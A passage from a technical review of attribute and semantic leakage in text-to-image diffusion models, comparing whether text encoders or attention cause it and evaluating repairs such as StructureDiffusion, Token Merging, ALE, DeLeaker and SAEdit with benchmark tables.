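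In Rassin and colleagues' control, DALL-E 2 did not draw golden fish when the prompt lacked the word "gold", so it does not simply make fish golden by default. The word may still turn fish golden only because goldfish exist. The prompt "a fish and a purple ingot" would help test this. If the fish turned purple, the model would probably have a general fault in assigning colours, because purple fish are rare in photographs.

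Replacing a word with a description tests whether the word itself matters. Sealed letters almost disappeared from the images when "a large water mammal" replaced "seal", so that error depended on the word and its second meaning. A construction crane appeared even when the prompt described the bird without naming it, so that association must have formed between concepts, in the encoder or later.

If the text encoder reads only forwards, "fish" can pick up "gold" in "a gold ingot and a fish" but not in "a fish and a gold ingot". A large difference between the two orders would therefore suggest that the encoder is mixing the words, but wouldn't prove it, because captions in the training data also follow regular word orders. Finding no difference would be little evidence either way, since joint attention can still mix the words later.

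When Wang and colleagues told the models not to let the label affect the scene, leakage across all labels fell from 16.6% to 8.4%. GPT-Image-1.5 improved greatly, but Seedream 5.0 hardly improved. At least some of the leakage was therefore avoidable without changing the network, which fits a misunderstanding of the request better than a fixed fault in attention.

Commercial systems add another possible cause, because some rewrite the prompt before the image network receives it. On the deliberately difficult prompts of *GenOlympiad* (2026), GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, while another rewriter made almost no difference. If a hidden rewriter turns "a fish and a gold ingot" into a paragraph about a shimmering golden scene, the image network may draw exactly what it was given. To distinguish errors caused by the encoder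 from those caused by attention, researchers need an open model whose vectors they can replace directly, as in the patching experiments that traced most of FLUX's misread words to its text encoder.

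## Attempts to confine an edit to one word, and what they reveal

If "gold" turns the fish golden because the text encoder mixed the words, encoding "a fish" and "a gold ingot" separately should prevent it. If attention is the cause, separate encoding will do little, but limiting attention should help. A repair can therefore test the cause, provided it changes only one thing. Most published methods change several, so the stripped-down versions that researchers tested along the way are often more informative than the finished methods.

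### Encoding each phrase separately

*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early fix called StructureDiffusion. It splits the prompt into phrases, such as "a fish" and "a gold ingot", and encodes each separately. The values in cross-attention come from these separate encodings, while the keys still come from the full prompt. Since the keys determine where a word acts and the values determine what it adds, "fish" acts in the same places as before but adds nothing from "a gold ingot".

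Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, list its scores on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for prompts with several objects and attributes. A model that answers questions about pictures checks whether each object has the colour, texture or shape given in the prompt, and a perfect score is 1. The table also includes Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens the attention to each object's word, and several versions of Hu and colleagues' own method.

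| Generator | Repair | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | None | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | StructureDiffusion | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.422 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Attend-and-Excite | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.452 |
| SDXL | None | 0.637 | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| SDXL | Merged tokens and new end markers | 0.658 | 0.583 | 0.544 |
| SDXL | Concentrated attention only | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.513 |
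| SDXL | Merged tokens, new end markers and concentrated attention | 0.753 | 0.678 | 0.580 |
| SDXL | Full Token Merging method | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.605 |

On Stable Diffusion 2, StructureDiffusion's separate encoding made no useful difference, while Attend-and-Excite's changes to the attention raised the colour score by 0.13. Part of that gain may not come from reduced leakage, because a picture with no car also fails a question about a red car, and Attend-and-Excite was designed to make missing objects appear. StructureDiffusion's failure doesn't rule out the text encoder as a source of leakage, because the summary tokens still carried information from the whole prompt.

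### Merging an object with its attributes

Hu and colleagues first tested what CLIP's vectors contained. They took the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" and gave SDXL either all its vectors, only the one for "dog", or only those for the end markers. They then used an object detector to estimate how often sunglasses appeared in 100 pictures. The paper gives rates of 22.6%, 69.6% and 75.0%, apparently in that order. The first is oddly low for a prompt that asks for sunglasses, so the order may be wrong. But even at the lowest rate, the "dog" vector would often have added the cat's sunglasses.

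Their method, Token Merging, adds the vectors for an object and everything that belongs to it:

c(dog*) = c(dog) + c(wearing) + c(a) + c(hat)

This works because CLIP's vectors are roughly additive. When Hu and colleagues added the vectors for a dog and a hat from two separate prompts, the detection rate for hats was 69%, close to the 73% for "a dog wearing a hat". The merged vector has only one attention map, so the hat can't move to the cat while the dog stays in place. The method also replaces the end markers with those from "a cat and a dog", a prompt that doesn't mention a hat or sunglasses.

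Two further steps adjust the merged vectors during the first 20% of denoising. One concentrates each vector's attention by reducing the entropy of its map,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the map's total attention at each location. Attention spread evenly over all 1,024 locations has an entropy of 6.9, and attention spread evenly over 64 locations has an entropy of 4.2. The other step trains the merged vector to produce the same noise prediction as its phrase would, which should remove whatever it had picked up from the other animal.

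The table shows that these repairs depend on one another. Merging and new end markers raised the colour score by only 0.02, and concentrating the attention without them lowered it by 0.04, but all three together raised it by 0.12. Hu and colleagues' attention maps suggest that this happens because a map can be concentrated on the wrong animal. If "hat" has its own map, concentrating that map may fix the hat more firmly on the cat.

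The last step, which cleans the merged vectors, comes closest here to testing for mixing inside the word vectors. It added 0.01 for colour and texture and 0.03 for shape, far less than concentrating the attention of merged tokens did. It might have added more if the other repairs had not come first.

Token Merging did best on accessories, which need a second object in the right place. On 50 prompts like the one about the cat and the dog, GPT-4o scored SDXL at 0.49 out of 1 on average and the full method at 0.95.

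### End markers that still mix the objects

The end markers from "a cat and a dog" no longer contain the accessories, but they still contain both animals. Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, found that this was enough for one object's features to appear in the other. They edited a photograph to turn one object into a red diamond and another into a golden apple. They encoded the two phrases separately, took the end markers from "a diamond and an apple", and limited each phrase's attention to its own object. The apple still came out with diamond-like decoration.

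Their own method, ALE, gives each object a separate set of end markers as well. A segmentation network marks object i in the original picture with a mask mᵢ, and the cross-attention output becomes

A = Σᵢ (M ⊙ mᵢ)Vᵢ + (M ⊙ m_back)V_base

where ⊙ keeps only the attention from locations inside the mask. M contains the ordinary attention weights from the full prompt. The values Vᵢ come from object i's phrase alone, including that phrase's end markers, and V_base supplies the background. A location on the apple therefore receives nothing from an encoding that contains the diamond. Finally, the program copies the original picture back into the background at every denoising step.

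Mun and colleagues tested ALE on 3,000 edits of 20 pictures, with up to three objects per edit. To measure leakage between objects, they cut out each edited object and calculated its CLIP similarity to the descriptions of the others. A lower score is better, and ALE averaged 15.28, while four rival methods scored between 16.69 and 17.38. The score cannot fall to zero, because CLIP gives even an apple with no leakage some similarity to "a red pumpkin". The scores can therefore be used to rank methods, but we can't tell from 15.28 how much leakage remains.

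The partial versions show where the improvement came from. All the versions in this table encode the objects separately and restore the background.

| Limits each object's values to its own region | End markers | Leakage between objects | Match with the requested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | From the full prompt | 16.58 | 21.56 |
| Yes | From the full prompt | 15.81 | 21.86 |
| Yes | From an empty prompt | 15.33 | 21.25 |
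| Yes | Replaced with zeros | 15.23 | 20.78 |
| Yes | From each object's own phrase | 15.28 | 22.20 |

Limiting the values to each object's region reduced the leakage score by 0.77, and using separate end markers reduced it by another 0.53. Separating the end markers therefore accounted for about 40% of the improvement in this comparison, although Mun and colleagues call them the root cause of leakage. That share could change if the repairs were added in a different order. Without masks or background restoration, separate encoding scored 16.87, no better than the best competing method's 16.69. This agrees with StructureDiffusion's result on a different task.

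The low scores for leakage into the background are weaker evidence about the cause. Restoring the background lowered the score from 18.99 to 16.03, but this hides the leakage whatever its cause.

### Reducing attention between subjects

*DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the attention maps throughout denoising and leaves the text vectors unchanged. It weakens excessive attention between subjects and strengthens each subject's identity, without training or a layout from the user. In one example, a raccoon climbs a tree while a possum walks below, and the generator may give one animal's features to the other.

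To test DeLeaker, Ventura and colleagues built SLIM, a set of 1,130 human-verified examples of semantic leakage. They report that DeLeaker consistently beat every method they compared it with, even when the others received extra information, without reducing image quality. Because SLIM consists of known failures, it can be used to measure how well a repair works but not how often leakage occurs.

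DeLeaker's success suggests that, in the cases it repairs, at least part of the leakage arises while the image network is running. If the vector for "possum" already contained a raccoon's striped tail, weakening the attention between the animals would not remove the stripes. But the method also strengthens each subject's identity, which could hide a mixed text vector by making the correct features stronger.

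The same idea should help when someone steers a word with a direction. In the invented example of the bear and the bird, keeping the weight of "bear" fixed in the bird's part of the picture would leave only the direct term, which was too small to notice even at a strength of 40. But the bird's part could still copy grey from the bear's part, so a complete repair would also have to limit its attention to the bear's part.

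### Steering a single subject in CLIP-based models

Baumann and colleagues test interference more directly by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a direction to one subject's token. Their simplest directions, each the difference between two vectors for the same word, often have side effects. For example, the direction for a car's price also turned the car to face the other way.

They therefore also learn directions from the image network. For a noisy picture, let Δε be the difference between the noise predictions for "an old person" and "a young person". Training looks for one vector d that makes

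ε_θ(z_t, e + λd) ≈ ε + λΔε

over many pictures and strengths, where e is the vector for "person" and ε is the noise in the picture. The learned directions changed the rest of the picture less than the simple differences did, especially when λ was negative. But Δε covers the whole picture. If older people tend to appear in rooms with older furniture, the furniture can become part of the direction. The training prompts also describe a single subject, so nothing in the loss rewards leaving a second one alone.

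In the first version of their paper, Baumann and colleagues measured side effects over the whole picture, using 100 pictures per attribute at each strength, so the measure does not distinguish a change to a second person from a change to the background. The evidence about second subjects comes from grids of pictures in which the ages of a man and a woman vary separately. Each edit mainly affects its intended subject, but the two ages remain slightly correlated, even though the edit skips the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. In the version published in 2025, the researchers add a comparison of how well methods target one subject and conclude that no competing method offered both targeted and continuous control.

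If an edit that ages the man also slightly ages the woman, a second edit can cancel the side effect. Suppose one unit of strength on either token changes that person's age by 1 and the other's by 0.1. Applying strengths of about 1.01 to "man" and −0.10 to "woman" then ages the man by one unit and leaves the woman's age unchanged. This works only if the effects stay proportional to the strength and a known direction can reverse the side effect.

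Baumann and colleagues also combined their directions with Prompt-to-Prompt, Hertz and colleagues' technique of reusing the attention weights from the unedited picture. Starting the edit late had already reduced unrelated changes for the same amount of ageing. Adding Prompt-to-Prompt reduced them further but took twice the computation. Fixing the cross-attention weights removes the part of the leak that comes from the softmax and leaves only the direct term. The improvement therefore suggests that changes in attention contribute to the leak in practice, as they do in the formula, although a more stable layout could account for some of the improvement.

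### Steering in newer models

SAEdit, by Kamenetsky and colleagues, builds its directions from sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder has 65,536 entries, of which about 300 are active for each T5 token. To find a direction for laughing, SAEdit compares the features for "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and keeps those whose activation rises most proportionally. It repeats this for 100 pairs of sentences, then combines the results into the direction they have most in common. The features come from unlabelled text, but SAEdit selects them using a named edit, so it doesn't test whether each feature has one meaning.

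The program adds the direction to a token's features and decodes the result:

e′ = S_dec(S_enc(e) + ωd)

S_enc and S_dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and ω is the steering strength. Because the decoder is linear, every token receives the same change per unit of strength, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The strength also increases during denoising. In one example, an image of an angry woman, a constant strength altered her hair colour, necklace and dress, while a gradually increasing strength preserved them. Baumann and colleagues get a similar effect in SDXL by starting the edit late, so in both kinds of model much of the unwanted change seems to enter during the early steps, when the layout forms.

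Kamenetsky and colleagues made 432 edits to 63 pictures and found that SAEdit combined a strong edit with a well-preserved picture better than its rivals. People also preferred it for preservation in 59% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the rival. But every prompt in this test describes one person, and people judged preservation by that person's identity. The evidence that editing one person leaves a second unchanged consists of selected pictures, including a grid in which a woman laughs more and a man grows older with no visible interference between the edits.

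The failures they show are different because each involves only one subject. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. So either the directions are entangled, or each represents one concept that the generator cannot apply without changing something else. Limiting the edit to one token can't fix either problem.

SliderEdit works with instructions instead of single words. Zarei and colleagues train small additions to the weights of FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit so that a user can vary the strength of one instruction while the others still apply. Their 2026 follow-up, *SliderEdit++*, reports that earlier sliders could jump abruptly, reverse partway, or interfere with one another when people used several together. It introduces SlideBench, a benchmark that measures all three problems.

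SliderEdit++ trains the whole path from no edit to full edit, where earlier methods trained only the two ends. This can matter for interference because two sliders may combine well at full strength but disturb each other halfway. Its overall score was 18.5% higher than the strongest rival's, but that score combines smoothness with separation, so we can't tell from it how much of the interference disappeared. Two instructions can also concern the same person, as when adding a laugh changes the hairstyle, which is a different problem from an edit to one animal changing another, such as a bear and a bird.

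### When isolation removes too much

Context causes leakage, but the generator also needs it to distinguish between the meanings of "bat". In "a bat hangs from the roof of a cave", encoding "a bat" alone discards every clue that it is an animal. Kaplan and colleagues' repair for misread words avoids this by encoding each word with its own modifiers. Deciding which words to include is hard. In the prompt about bats around a baseball stadium, "fly" indicates the animal and "stadium" suggests the wrong meaning, but a program that splits text into noun phrases would discard both.

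When Hu and colleagues built SDXL prompts from token vectors encoded in different prompts, and kept the rest of Token Merging the same, objects often disappeared from the picture. They suspect that the vectors lacked context from one another. Newer generators seem to work better with vectors encoded in isolation. Spingarn and colleagues' context-free word vectors usually worked at least as well as the originals in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but rarely did in SDXL. The models whose encoders cause the most trouble may therefore also depend most on the context those encoders add.

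Summary tokens involve the same trade-off. In Mun and colleagues' tests, replacing the end markers with zeros gave the lowest leakage between objects but also the worst match with the requested edit. Using end markers from each object's own phrase instead gave almost the same leakage and the best match. The image network apparently needs a summary to work well, but for these edits the summary doesn't have to cover the whole prompt.

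However, these edits are easy cases. ALE's benchmark tests changes to an object's colour, material or kind, but not changes to pose or style, or adding or removing objects. A generator can draw a red pumpkin without information about the golden apple beside it. But in "a bear chasing a bird", the bear's pose depends on the bird, and neither "a bear" nor "a bird" mentions the chase. ALE keeps the attention weights from the full prompt, which may preserve some of the relation, but its benchmark can't show whether they preserve enough of it.

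Some changes outside the edited subject are also reasonable. If an edit makes a bear wet, the ground beneath it should probably be wet too. Baumann and colleagues make this point about their edit that aged a woman and also changed her sofa and plants. They regard such correlations as useful for making plausible pictures and treat removing them as optional. A method that changes nothing outside the subject would score best on most preservation measures, even though it could leave the wet bear on dry ground.

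### Likely causes in older and newer models

The evidence suggests that attention is the main cause of leakage from ordinary prompts in CLIP-based models, and that the end markers, which summarise the whole prompt, are a second cause. Encoding the words separately did not help in either study that allows a comparison. Word vectors do pick up information from other words, as the dog with the cat's sunglasses shows, but removing that information makes little difference while the end markers still describe the whole prompt and each attribute can still go to the wrong object.

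By contrast, when someone adds a direction to "man" after the text encoder in SDXL, every other text vector stays unchanged, yet the woman's age still changes slightly with the man's. The cause must lie in the image network, either in how cross-attention distributes its weights or in how parts of the picture influence each other. Part of the correlation may come from the training pictures, since couples in photographs tend to be close in age. The generator could then make the woman older because the man beside her looks old.

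In newer models, no single main cause explains both problems. When FLUX misinterprets a word, the cause is usually the text encoder, and Kaplan and colleagues' replacement vectors corrected more of these errors than limiting attention to boxes did. Adding a direction after the encoder avoids that fault, but joint attention can spread the edit to other words from the first layer on. The pictures from SAEdit suggest that little of the edit spreads at moderate strengths. In Skierś and colleagues' two-subject examples on SDXL-DMD, only strong edits spread, which suggests that cross-attention also gives the second subject some protection. Neither set of pictures shows how often edits spread, and the interference between sliders in SliderEdit++ is a reason not to assume that spreading is rare.
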